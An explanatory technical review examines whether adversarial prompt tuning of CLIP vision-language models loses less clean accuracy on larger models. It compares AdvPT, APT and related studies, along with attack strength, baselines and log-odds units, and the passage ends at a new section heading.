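# Does making prompt-tuned vision-language models robust cost less accuracy as the models grow?

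## What is the robustness–generalisation gap, and how can it be compared across model sizes?

Vision-language models are neural networks that learn from images and their accompanying text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Given an image and a list of possible labels, CLIP picks the label that fits best, even if it hasn't been given labelled examples of those classes. Engineers can make it more accurate on a particular task by tuning the *prompt*, the short text that contains each label. An attacker can sharply reduce its accuracy by adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to the image. Adversarial prompt tuning aims to limit this damage by tuning the prompt on attacked images, without changing the model's weights.

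A prompt tuned on attacked images tends to be less accurate on ordinary images, or on classes left out of the tuning, than a prompt tuned on ordinary images. This loss of accuracy is the robustness–generalisation gap. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reported a smaller gap in the larger of two CLIP models. If that holds generally, larger models lose less accuracy when their prompts are tuned for robustness. But the answer can change with the kind of accuracy measured, the baseline and the units, and published studies differ on all three.

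### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained the two together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted the encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

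Classification reuses this machinery. Each class name goes into a sentence, the text encoder turns the sentences into vectors t₁, t₂ and so on, and the image encoder turns the picture x into a vector z. The probability of class k is then

p(k | x) = exp(cos(z, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, tⱼ)/τ)

This is a softmax, a formula that turns any set of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The temperature τ, a small number that CLIP learns in training, stretches the differences between scores. Radford and colleagues capped the stretching at a factor of 100, which corresponds to τ = 0.01. At that setting, two classes whose cosines differ by 0.02 differ in probability by a factor of about 7. Small movements of the vectors can therefore change the answer, which is part of what an attacker exploits.

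The wording of the sentence also affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous, since "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. Using the template "a photo of a [class]" instead raised accuracy by 1.3 points on ImageNet, the standard test set of 1,000 everyday categories, and averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Such templates are called hand-crafted prompts because people write them rather than learning them from data.

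Radford and colleagues also point out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier applied to the image encoder's output. Changing a text prompt therefore moves the boundaries between classes but does not change the vector that the image encoder produces for a given picture. If an attack has pushed that vector towards the wrong class, a text prompt can correct the prediction only by moving the boundaries.

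### Learning the prompt instead of writing it

CoOp, a method that Kaiyang Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the words of the template with learnable vectors. The prompt for class k becomes

[v₁][v₂]…[v_M][class k]

where each v has the length of a word's vector inside the text encoder. Gradient descent adjusts the v's until the right classes score highly on a set of labelled images, often only 16 per class. Both encoders stay frozen. In CLIP's base-size models a word vector has 512 entries, so a prompt of 16 vectors has 8,192 adjustable numbers, against roughly 150 million in the model.

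The vectors can be shared by all classes, or each class can have its own set. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested both in the adversarial setting. Separate vectors did better with plenty of training data and worse with one example per class. With separate vectors, a class that was absent from the tuning has none, so the method cannot classify it. Any test on new classes therefore needs shared vectors.

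### Adversarial images and adversarial training

An adversarial image is an ordinary image x plus a perturbation δ computed to make a model err. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by up to four steps.

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the image (often with a little random noise) and repeats one update:

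xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ]

Here L is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇L gives the direction to move each pixel to increase it. Each step moves every pixel by α in that direction, and the projection Π then limits each pixel's total change to ε. Li and colleagues used 3 steps in training and 100 in testing, with budgets (ε) of 1/255 and 4/255. Zhang and colleagues trained with 10 steps at 8/255 and tested with 40 steps at 16/255. Because the attacks differ, robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) cannot be compared directly between the two papers.

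The choice of L matters at least as much as the number of steps. The PGD attack of Zhang and colleagues pushes the attacked image's vector away from the clean image's vector and does not use the prompt. Li and colleagues attack the classification itself, which depends on the prompt. On a ViT-B/32 model, they tested every pairing of six attack prompts with six defender's prompts. For five of the defender's prompts, the attack was strongest when it used the same prompt, and for the sixth it fell 0.06 points short of the strongest. An attack that ignores a learned prompt therefore probably overstates that prompt's robustness. The proper test is an adaptive attack, which is built with full knowledge of the defence.

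AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, removes some of the evaluator's discretion by running four attacks in a fixed configuration. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these targets specific wrong classes. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth is a random search that needs no gradients, so it catches defences that only make gradients useless. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks.

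The choice of attack can change how prompts compare. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested several prompts at 4/255 on classes outside the tuning set, averaging over ten datasets. Under PGD, FAP, which learns prompts for both encoders, classified 15.0% of images correctly, about the same as the hand-crafted prompt's 14.9%. Under AutoAttack, FAP was one point behind, with 12.2% against 13.2%. Every robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

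Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. For prompts, the goal is

min over v of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, v, y) ]

where v is the set of prompt vectors, y the correct label and E the average over training images. The inner maximum is the attacker, finding the worst perturbation for the current prompt. The outer minimum is the defender, adjusting the prompt to do as well as possible against it. In practice PGD approximates the inner part, and the two alternate. This is the method of Li and colleagues, who call it adversarial prompt tuning, or APT. They also tried a cheaper version that computes the attacks once, against a fixed hand-crafted prompt, and found it much less effective. Zhang and colleagues take a similar shortcut in their own method, AdvPT: they attack every training image once, store the resulting vectors and tune the prompt on those.

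The choice of encoder also complicates the comparison. Li and colleagues found that prompt tuning did little to make an ordinary CLIP encoder robust, so they used one that had already been adversarially trained with a method called TeCoA. Chen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments. Adversarial training itself lowers the encoder's clean accuracy, so the baseline already includes that loss before prompt tuning begins.

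### What papers mean by "generalisation"

The word covers several measurements, and they can move in opposite directions for the same prompt.

Zhang and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unseen, unaltered test images from the classes used to tune the prompt. In most research on prompt learning, the word refers to a harder test. Researchers split a dataset's classes into base classes, which they use to tune the prompt, and new classes, which they hold out, and then measure accuracy on the new classes. In a variant of this test, they tune the prompt on ImageNet and test it on different datasets. The third meaning is accuracy under distribution shift, where the classes stay the same but the type of image changes, for instance from photographs to sketches.

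Chen and colleagues ran all of these tests on APT and the hand-crafted prompt, using the same robust ViT-B/32 encoder and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives the average results with 16 training images per class, with robust accuracy measured under PGD.

| Test | Clean accuracy, hand-crafted → APT | Robust accuracy, hand-crafted → APT |
|---|---|---|
| Base classes (11 datasets) | 44.5% → 58.6% | 14.6% → 27.4% |
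| New classes (same 11 datasets) | 42.2% → 30.1% | 16.1% → 11.0% |
| Tuned on ImageNet, tested on 10 other datasets | 33.0% → 31.5% | 10.9% → 11.7% |
| Tuned on ImageNet, tested on 4 shifted versions of it | 23.1% → 23.3% | 6.9% → 7.7% |

Robust tuning here raised clean accuracy by 14 points on base classes, lowered it by 12 on new ones and left it almost unchanged under distribution shift. A claim that "the generalisation gap shrinks with scale" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which row it refers to.

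The term "robustness" has the same problem. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that scaling up its CLIP models "significantly enhances the robustness of visual representations", and the largest model's average accuracy over ImageNet and five related test sets is only 0.2 points below its accuracy on ImageNet alone. This result concerns distribution shift, since no attacker altered any of the images. One set, ImageNet-A, is called "adversarial" only because its natural photographs fool many classifiers. The average also hides larger drops on some sets. The same model is 5.9 points below its ImageNet accuracy on a re-collected version of ImageNet and 9.1 points below on sketches, but high scores on test sets with far fewer classes raise the average.

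### The cost of robustness and the clean–robust gap

"Gap" can refer to either of two differences in accuracy. The robustness cost is a baseline prompt's accuracy minus the robustly tuned prompt's accuracy on the same clean images. The clean–robust gap is the clean accuracy of a single prompt minus its robust accuracy.

The clean–robust gap can be badly misleading because it can narrow when accuracy falls and widen when accuracy improves. A model that guessed at random would have almost no gap. In the table above, replacing the hand-crafted prompt with APT narrowed the gap on new classes from 26 points to 19, but both accuracies fell, and clean accuracy fell more. On base classes, APT improved both accuracies, and the gap widened slightly, from 29.9 points to 31.2.

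The scaling question concerns how much clean accuracy is lost by making a prompt robust, and that loss depends on the baseline. On the base classes of Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, Chen and colleagues find that APT raises clean accuracy from 40.7% with the hand-crafted prompt to 84.9%. Li and colleagues instead compare the robust prompt with one tuned on clean images as in CoOp. On the full Flowers102, they find that the robust prompt loses 2.3 points of clean accuracy and gains 11.2 points of robust accuracy. These results are compatible because the hand-crafted prompt was not tuned on labelled flowers, so the benefit of training on labels outweighs the harm of training on attacked images. The clean-tuned baseline used the same labels as the robust prompt, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the attack.

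The clean-tuned prompt is therefore the right baseline for familiar classes. For new classes, it helps to compare against both the clean-tuned prompt and the hand-crafted one. Accuracy lost relative to the hand-crafted prompt combines the effect of tuning itself with the effect of tuning on attacked images, and only a comparison with the clean-tuned prompt can separate the two.

Summary scores make the comparison harder still. Chen and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy on base and new classes, an average that low values dominate. Readers can't work out from this score how much accuracy a method loses in becoming robust. APT (22.5) and the hand-crafted prompt (22.7) score almost the same, although one is 14 points better on base classes and 12 points worse on new ones.

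### Units for comparing costs across sizes

Suppose two models of different sizes have gone through the same robust tuning, and each has a clean-tuned baseline. The simplest way to compare their accuracy losses is in percentage points. Another is to divide each loss by the baseline accuracy, which gives the share of correct answers lost. Larger models usually start with higher accuracy, and neither measure accounts for how few mistakes a model near 100% makes to begin with.

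An invented example shows the effect. Two models take a test of 1,900 images.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with clean-tuned prompt | 1,520 (80.0%) | 1,824 (96.0%) |
| Correct with robust prompt | 1,425 (75.0%) | 1,800 (94.7%) |
| Loss in percentage points | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Loss as a share of baseline accuracy | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Growth in the number of errors | 25% | 32% |
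| Odds of a correct answer | 4 → 3 | 24 → 18 |
| Loss in log-odds | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The larger model lost about a quarter as many percentage points of accuracy as the smaller one. But robust tuning cut the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers per wrong one) by exactly a quarter in both models. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, therefore fell by the same 0.29 (the logarithm of 4/3). Errors rose by a slightly larger proportion in the larger model.

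Log-odds are preferable to percentage points because the same harm to a model's margins produces a smaller fall in points as accuracy approaches 100%. An image's margin is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, and the model is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margins follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal, with mean μ and spread s. The log-odds of a correct answer are then μ/s. If robust tuning lowers every margin by d, the log-odds fall by d/s whatever the starting accuracy. The fall in accuracy is roughly p(1 − p) times as large, where p is the accuracy as a proportion, and p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

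The distortion can also go the other way, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. *EVA-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) lists zero-shot accuracies for OpenAI's original models that illustrate both directions. On Oxford Pets, accuracy rises from 89.1% for ViT-B/16 to 93.5% for the larger ViT-L/14, so with a small, equal loss in log-odds, the larger model would lose about 37% fewer points. On FGVC Aircraft, accuracy rises from 24.4% to 31.4%, and with the same loss in log-odds, the larger model would lose about 17% more points. If a scaling trend in points appears on easy datasets and reverses on hard ones, it may therefore be a product of the arithmetic.

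Log-odds also have drawbacks. Near the accuracy ceiling, they depend on a handful of errors, some of which may be wrong labels in the test set. They should be computed separately for each dataset, because the log-odds of an average accuracy are not the average of the log-odds. And someone deploying a model cares about how many extra mistakes it makes, which percentage points measure directly. But the loss in points can shrink just because accuracy is closer to its ceiling, so a smaller loss is weak evidence that scale eases the conflict between accuracy and robustness unless the loss in log-odds shrinks too.

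Neither unit measures how much robustness a model gained for the accuracy it lost. A model can lose little clean accuracy because it gained little robustness. Li and colleagues adapted the same robust encoder in two ways at 4/255, with 16 images per class. APT with separate vectors for each class reached 54.2% clean and 20.7% robust accuracy, while adversarial training of a new linear layer reached 51.5% and 22.9%. We can't tell from these figures alone which method lost less clean accuracy for the robustness it gained.

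The remedy is to compare the drop in clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy. This means tuning each model several times with training attacks of different strengths, plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and reading the drop off each curve at the same robust accuracy, say 30% under AutoAttack at 4/255. It takes many more runs than a single table entry, and it may fail because the curves don't overlap in robust accuracy. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a robust ViT-L/14 with a hand-crafted prompt classified 35.5% of base-class images correctly under PGD, averaged over ten datasets, while a robust ViT-B/32 reached only 26.2% even after adversarial prompt tuning. When the curves don't overlap, one can compare the models at equal gains in robust accuracy, or attack the larger model harder, but these comparisons may give different answers.

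The most convincing evidence that robustness reduces accuracy less in larger models would be a smaller drop in log-odds from a clean-tuned baseline, at equal robust accuracy. Readers can convert published accuracies into log-odds, but matching models on robust accuracy usually requires new experiments.

### What counts as a larger model

In the names of CLIP's backbones, "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The letter after "ViT" gives the size of the network (Base, Large, Huge, then g for "giant"), and the number gives the side length of a patch in pixels, so a smaller number means more patches per image.

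The parameter counts below come from the two EVA-CLIP papers, except for ViT-B/32. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports 151 million parameters in total for that model. Subtracting the text encoder's 63 million leaves about 88 million for the image encoder. LAION-2B is a public collection of 2.3 billion English image–text pairs, and OpenCLIP is the open-source project that trained CLIP models on it.

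| Backbone | Image-encoder parameters | Patch side (pixels) | Patches in a 224-pixel image | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | about 88 million | 32 | 49 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs, or LAION-2B (OpenCLIP) |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 16 | 196 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs, or LAION-2B (OpenCLIP) |
| ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 14 | 256 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs, or LAION-2B (OpenCLIP) |
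| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | 14 | 256 | LAION-2B (OpenCLIP) |
| ViT-g/14 | 1.0 billion | 14 | 256 | LAION-2B (OpenCLIP) |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 17.5 billion | 14 | 256 | about 2 billion pairs from LAION-2B and COYO-700M, plus smaller image and video sets |

The models in the first two rows, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, are almost the same size. B/32 has slightly more parameters because its first layer processes four times as many pixels per patch. B/16 divides the image into smaller patches and therefore needs more computation: 20.6 billion multiply–accumulate operations against 7.4 billion for B/32, by the count of Cherti and colleagues. Trained on the same data for equally long, B/16 scored 70.2% on ImageNet and B/32 66.5%. On ImageNet-A the difference was almost 13 points. So if making the model robust lowers accuracy less for B/16 than for B/32, model size is not the reason. Comparing B/32 with L/14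 changes both model size and patch size, so it cannot show which one is responsible for a difference. Comparing B/16 with L/14 isolates the effect of model size much better, because the patch size hardly changes.

Pretraining data is a second confounder. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP's have the same architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, yet Sun and colleagues report ImageNet-A accuracy of 70.8% for OpenAI's model and 48.0% for OpenCLIP's. Cherti and colleagues also found that accuracy on ImageNet and its shifted versions improved faster with computation in OpenAI's series than in their own, and they suspect the training data is the cause. Extending a trend from OpenAI's L/14 to OpenCLIP's H/14 therefore changes the pretraining data as well as the model size.

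Differences in training length can also distort comparisons between model sizes. In the scaling study by Cherti and colleagues, ViT-g/14 scored 76.7% on ImageNet and the smaller ViT-H/14 scored 78.0%, because the larger model was trained on 13 billion samples and the smaller one on 34 billion. Their B/16, L/14 and H/14 models were all trained on 34 billion samples from LAION-2B, so these three are about the best set available for isolating the effect of size.

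Even on that ladder, the text encoder grows along with the image encoder, from 63 million parameters to 124 million and then 354 million. This matters for prompt tuning because the prompt vectors go into the text encoder. Word vectors have 512 entries in the base models and 768 in ViT-L/14, so a prompt of 16 vectors has 8,192 adjustable numbers in the base models and 12,288 in ViT-L/14.

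## What did the first comparison of two CLIP sizes find, and does it survive a stronger attack?

The claim that larger models lose less accuracy from robust tuning comes from work on AdvPT, a method that Zhang and colleagues released in November 2023 and presented the next year at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. They tuned prompts on attacked images for two sizes of CLIP and compared them with CoOp prompts, which are tuned on ordinary images. The AdvPT prompts were slightly less accurate on ordinary test images, and the loss was smaller on the larger model. But the attacks in those tests did not use the learned prompt. When the same group later let the attacker use it, each of two base-size models with AdvPT prompts classified only 0.1% of attacked images correctly. The loss of accuracy may therefore have been small only because the prompts gained little robustness.

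### How AdvPT learns a prompt

AdvPT attacks the image encoder once, before tuning starts. It runs ten steps of PGD on each training image to search for a change of at most 8/255 per pixel value that moves the image's embedding (the vector the encoder produces) far from where it was. The attack measures this displacement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It uses no class labels or text.

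The image encoder then converts each attacked image into an embedding, which AdvPT stores in what Zhang and colleagues call an adversarial embedding bank. After that, the method no longer needs the encoder.

The prompt for each class consists of 32 learnable vectors followed by the class name, and all classes share the same 32 vectors. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The frozen text encoder turns the K prompts into K text embeddings, which form a matrix T.
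2. AdvPT draws a batch B of stored embeddings and computes the scores S = BT, one for each pairing of an image with a class.
3. The cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability) measures the error.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the 32 vectors to reduce the loss, while the text encoder's weights stay fixed.

CoOp learns its vectors in the same way but from clean images, which makes it the natural clean-tuned baseline.

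The stored embeddings make AdvPT fast. On the Pets dataset, it took at most a tenth as long as adversarial training of the encoder. But AdvPT doesn't recompute the attack as the prompt changes, so it trains the prompt against only one fixed displacement per training image.

### The comparison with CoOp

Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, which differ greatly in size but have nearly the same patch size. The eight datasets cover flowers, pets, food, scenes (SUN397), textures (DTD), satellite photographs (EuroSAT), human actions (UCF101) and everyday categories (ImageNet). The main test attack was 40-step PGD with a budget of 16/255, twice the training budget.

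The two set-ups differed in more than model size. The learning rate was 0.005 for ViT-B/16 and 0.002 for ViT-L/14, and the larger model's prompt had 24,576 adjustable numbers, compared with 16,384 for the smaller model's. The longer list of adjustable numbers probably made little difference, since varying the number of prompt vectors from 1 to 50 on Pets had little effect on robustness.

One bar chart per dataset shows the clean and robust accuracy of AdvPT and CoOp on both models. From these charts, Zhang and colleagues conclude that AdvPT is much more robust than CoOp but has slightly lower clean accuracy, and that this "drawback is mitigated as the model scale increases". They don't print the numbers behind the bars, so readers can't calculate the average loss or check whether it also shrinks in log-odds. The comparison also covers only one smaller and one larger model, which is too few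 to establish a trend because a straight line passes through any two points.

The paper does give figures for another classifier trained on clean images, a linear probe, which is a new classification layer on top of the frozen image encoder. Zhang and colleagues included it to check whether extra training data alone would make CLIP robust, and it did not. The probe also provides a rough clean-tuned baseline for seven of the datasets (all but ImageNet). On ViT-B/16, the probe averaged 86.9% clean accuracy and AdvPT 78.1%, a shortfall of 8.8 points. On ViT-L/14, the averages were 89.7% and 85.2%, a shortfall of 4.6 points. The shortfall was smaller in the larger model on all of these datasets except Pets.

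These figures support the claim less strongly than they first appear to. The shortfall fell by almost half in percentage points, but only by about a fifth in log-odds (from 0.77 to 0.60, computed for each dataset and then averaged). Much of the apparent improvement comes from the larger model being closer to 100%. A linear probe also learns a separate set of weights for every class, so it would probably beat a prompt of 32 shared vectors even if nobody attacked the training images. EuroSAT alone accounts for more than 40% of the total shortfall on either model, and there is no way to tell how much of that is due to the attack.

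### No average loss against hand-crafted prompts

Compared with a hand-crafted prompt, AdvPT does not lose clean accuracy on average at either size. The table gives averages over the eight datasets, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' reported results. RAP is a black-box attack that computes its perturbations on a different network, here a ResNet-50, and applies them to CLIP.

| Test | ViT-B/16, hand-crafted → AdvPT | ViT-L/14, hand-crafted → AdvPT |
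|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 66.8% → 77.0% | 73.7% → 84.3% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 16/255 | 13.6% → 37.0% | 29.9% → 52.2% |
| RAP | 50.3% → 59.6% | 61.9% → 72.1% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% → 17.3% | 0.0% → 15.3% |

Clean accuracy rose by 10.2 points on the smaller model and 10.6 on the larger, so model size made almost no difference to the average gain. The gains come from the labelled examples, which the hand-crafted prompt did not use.

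The same advantage can be mistaken for robustness. Under the RAP attack, AdvPT's lead over the hand-crafted prompt was about as large as on clean images. Both prompts lost roughly a quarter of their correct answers on ViT-B/16 and about 15% on ViT-L/14, so AdvPT scored higher mainly because it was more accurate before the attack. This may also explain its results with DiffPure, a defence that uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations before classification. Under AutoAttack, adding AdvPT to DiffPure raised average accuracy by about 15 points on both models. But once DiffPure has removed most of a perturbation, any prompt better fitted to the dataset should help, including one tuned on clean images.

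Individual datasets moved in different directions:

| Dataset | Change in clean accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Change in clean accuracy, ViT-L/14 | AdvPT under AutoAttack, ViT-B/16 | AdvPT under AutoAttack, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | +16.2 | +18.3 | 23.3% | 19.2% |
| Pets | +2.2 | −0.7 | 7.2% | 3.3% |
| Food101 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| SUN397 | +8.1 | +8.8 | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| DTD | +23.5 | +19.7 | 28.9% | 25.7% |
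| EuroSAT | +20.3 | +21.1 | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| UCF101 | +10.3 | +12.3 | 18.5% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet | +3.0 | +5.0 | 11.0% | 9.0% |

Food101 fits the scaling claim. Its accuracy loss is 1.7 points on the smaller model and almost zero on the larger one, and in log-odds the loss falls from 0.14 to 0.01. Pets shows the opposite trend, with a gain of 2.2 points on the smaller model and a loss of 0.7 on the larger one.

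Zhang and colleagues also tested their ImageNet-tuned prompts on four variants of ImageNet. On ViT-B/16, AdvPT was 1.8 points more accurate than the hand-crafted prompt on ImageNetV2 (a re-collected test set) and 3.1 points more accurate on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions). It was less accurate by 1.4 points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A and by 1.3 points on sketches. On ViT-L/14, it was more accurate on all four, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. Under attack, AdvPT's average gain across the four sets was just under 8 points on both models.

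The two small losses on ViT-B/16 became small gains on ViT-L/14, which is consistent with the scaling claim. But both the losses and the gains are too small to be strong evidence. In the first version of the paper, the sketch test used 1,000 sampled images, so a loss of 1.3 points meant 13 more mistakes. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the attack, because they lack a clean-tuned baseline.

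### Attacks that do not use the learned prompt

The PGD attack in the AdvPT tests pushes an image's embedding in any direction, so it can miss a much smaller change that would move the embedding across a boundary between classes. AutoAttack instead targets the match between image and text. With hand-crafted prompts, ViT-L/14 classified 29.9% of images correctly under PGD, 16 points more than ViT-B/16, but both models fell to 0.0% on all eight datasets under AutoAttack.

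Zhang and colleagues left AutoAttack out of the first version of the paper as beyond its scope, arguing that it needs a classification layer to attack. They listed the narrow range of attacks as a limitation. Their reason for excluding AutoAttack is weak, because CLIP's text embeddings act as a classification layer. The final version added AutoAttack, no longer listed that limitation and kept the same scaling claim.

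AdvPT's advantage from size also reverses under AutoAttack. AdvPT was 15 points more robust on ViT-L/14 than on ViT-B/16 against PGD, but 2 points less robust against AutoAttack, where the larger model did worse on seven of the eight datasets. The larger model may have lost less clean accuracy, but it also gained less protection against the stronger attack.

Even the AutoAttack figures are probably far too high. The final paper assumes an attacker who knows both encoders completely but has no "knowledge of prompt tuning". Such an attacker has to craft images against some other text, presumably the hand-crafted prompt. Tuning moves the decision boundaries, so an image that fools the model with the hand-crafted prompt may not fool it with the learned one. The 17.3% on ViT-B/16 may therefore measure how often an attack on one prompt fails to carry over to another.

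### The retest with an informed attacker

*NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group two years later, describes the earlier threat model as restricted and replaces it with one in which the attacker can use the learned prompt. The old attack maximised KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ), the divergence between the clean and attacked embeddings, where f is the image encoder. The new one maximises the classification loss L( cos(f(x + δ), g(T)), y ), where g is the text encoder, T is the set of class prompts with their learned vectors, and y is the correct class. The retest covered eleven datasets and used a budget of 1/255, one-sixteenth of the budget in the original PGD tests.

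| Test | ViT-B/16, hand-crafted → AdvPT | ViT-B/32, hand-crafted → AdvPT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 65.3% → 73.9% | 62.0% → 73.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1/255 | 6.0% → 4.4% | 4.9% → 6.3% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |

AdvPT kept its advantage on clean images but lost it under attack. On ViT-B/16, it did slightly worse than the hand-crafted prompt under PGD. Its best AutoAttack result on any single dataset was 0.6%, for ViT-B/32 on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects. Higher scores were possible, since the group's new method, which also intervenes inside the image encoder, reached 48.9% on ViT-B/16.

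The prompts in the retest differed somewhat from the originals. The follow-up paper tunes on 16 images per class, and its default training attack has a budget of 1/255, compared with 8/255 in the original. Training on the stronger attack might have helped a little. But the two sets of prompts perform very similarly on ordinary images, with AdvPT's clean accuracy on ViT-B/16 differing by at most 1.7 points on the eight datasets that the papers share. To justify the original results, the original prompts would also have had to withstand a perturbation sixteen times as large.

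The likely reason for the collapse is that a text prompt leaves the image encoder as vulnerable as before. Zhang and colleagues measured how far an attack moves the encoder's output and got 8.63 for AdvPT and 8.67 for untuned CLIP. An attacker who knows AdvPT's class boundaries can shift the output in a way unlike the shifts in the embedding bank, and an ordinary encoder is so sensitive that a tiny change to the pixels can produce that shift.

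A robust encoder changes the picture somewhat. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, adapted AdvPT to the set-up of APT, which recomputes its attacks as the prompt changes. They used an adversarially trained ViT-B/32, a budget of 4/255 and an attacker with full access to the prompt. These are their averages over eleven datasets with all the training data:

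| Prompt | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 33.1% | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| AdvPT | 58.8% | 15.3% | 13.6% |
| APT | 54.9% | 23.7% | 19.6% |

Here AdvPT does add some robustness, about 4 points under AutoAttack, while APT adds about 10. (Two of the underlying entries look wrong because they are well above the corresponding PGD results, but correcting them would change the averages by only about a point.) AdvPT is also 3.9 points more accurate than APT on clean images. Comparing the methods only on clean accuracy would be misleading, because AdvPT loses less accuracy but also adds less robustness.

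### What the retest means for the scaling claim

The same problem affects the comparison between model sizes. If AdvPT's prompts add almost no robustness to ordinary CLIP encoders, the small drop in clean accuracy they cause is poor evidence of how much accuracy a model must lose to become truly robust, and so is an even smaller drop on a larger model.

The training procedure may have produced the difference between the two sizes. With hand-crafted prompts, ViT-L/14 kept about 41% of its correct answers under the PGD attack, while ViT-B/16 kept only 20%. The same attack budget therefore seems to have damaged the larger model's embeddings less. If this was also true in training, the embedding bank for ViT-L/14 was closer to a bank of clean-image embeddings, and a prompt tuned on it would be more like a CoOp prompt. That would explain the difference without assuming that larger models are better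 at combining accuracy with robustness. Comparing the distances between clean and stored embeddings in the two models would test this explanation, but the AdvPT paper does not report those distances.

The retest did not include ViT-L/14, so the 0.1% applies only to the two base-size models. ViT-L/14 would probably not do much better, because its encoder also had no adversarial training and it did slightly worse than ViT-B/16 under the earlier AutoAttack. The retest also does not change the clean accuracies, so AdvPT's loss relative to CoOp may really be smaller on ViT-L/14, whatever the reason.

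One argument for the original test is that real attackers often don't know the prompt. A company could tune a prompt on the public CLIP model and keep it secret, so an attacker might have to work from the public encoder alone. AdvPT resists that kind of attack to some extent, but the protection is fragile if the attacker can send images to the system and see its answers. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack on a related defence, which inserts learned vectors into an image-only vision transformer and trains them on attacks against the frozen model without its prompt. RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, cut accuracy to 5.1% for vectors trained with standard adversarial training and to 11.7% for vectors trained with TRADES, which also penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked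 images.

White-box tests of these visual prompts, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, went much as they had for AdvPT. With vectors in the first layer only and standard adversarial training, the model appeared to classify 87.6% of attacked images correctly, but that fell to 1.15% once the attacker took the prompt into account. The first result had already looked suspect because a single-step attack did more damage than a ten-step one, when extra steps should make an attack stronger. Eskandar and colleagues attribute this to gradient obfuscation, in which the gradients the attacker follows do not point towards images that would fool the model.

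They also repeated the test on three sizes of vision transformer, and the larger models did not rescue the defence. This is the nearest evidence on whether size helps a defence of this type. For prompts trained with TRADES in the same uninformed way, accuracy under the informed attack was 4.0% on the small model, 3.2% on the base model and 3.7% on the large one. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 92.6% and 94.1%, so anyone who trusted the uninformed attack would have concluded that the defence lost less accuracy as the model grew.

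Eskandar and colleagues then trained prompts against the informed attack, with a method they call ADAPT. In the version that uses a cross-entropy loss on the attacked images, accuracy under attack rose to 34.3% on the small model, 38.3% on the base model and 39.5% on the large one. Clean accuracy was 12.4, 13.6 and 13.3 points lower, respectively, than with the TRADES prompts. In log-odds, the loss grew with size, from 0.79 to 1.20 and 1.34. These figures don't isolate the accuracy lost to robustness, because the larger models also gained slightly more robustness and the two methods differ in their loss functions as well as their attacks. The figures also come from image-only models without a text encoder. But in this experiment, where the robustness held up against an informed attacker, the larger models did not lose less accuracy.

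## Do later prompt-tuning methods cost less on stronger encoders?

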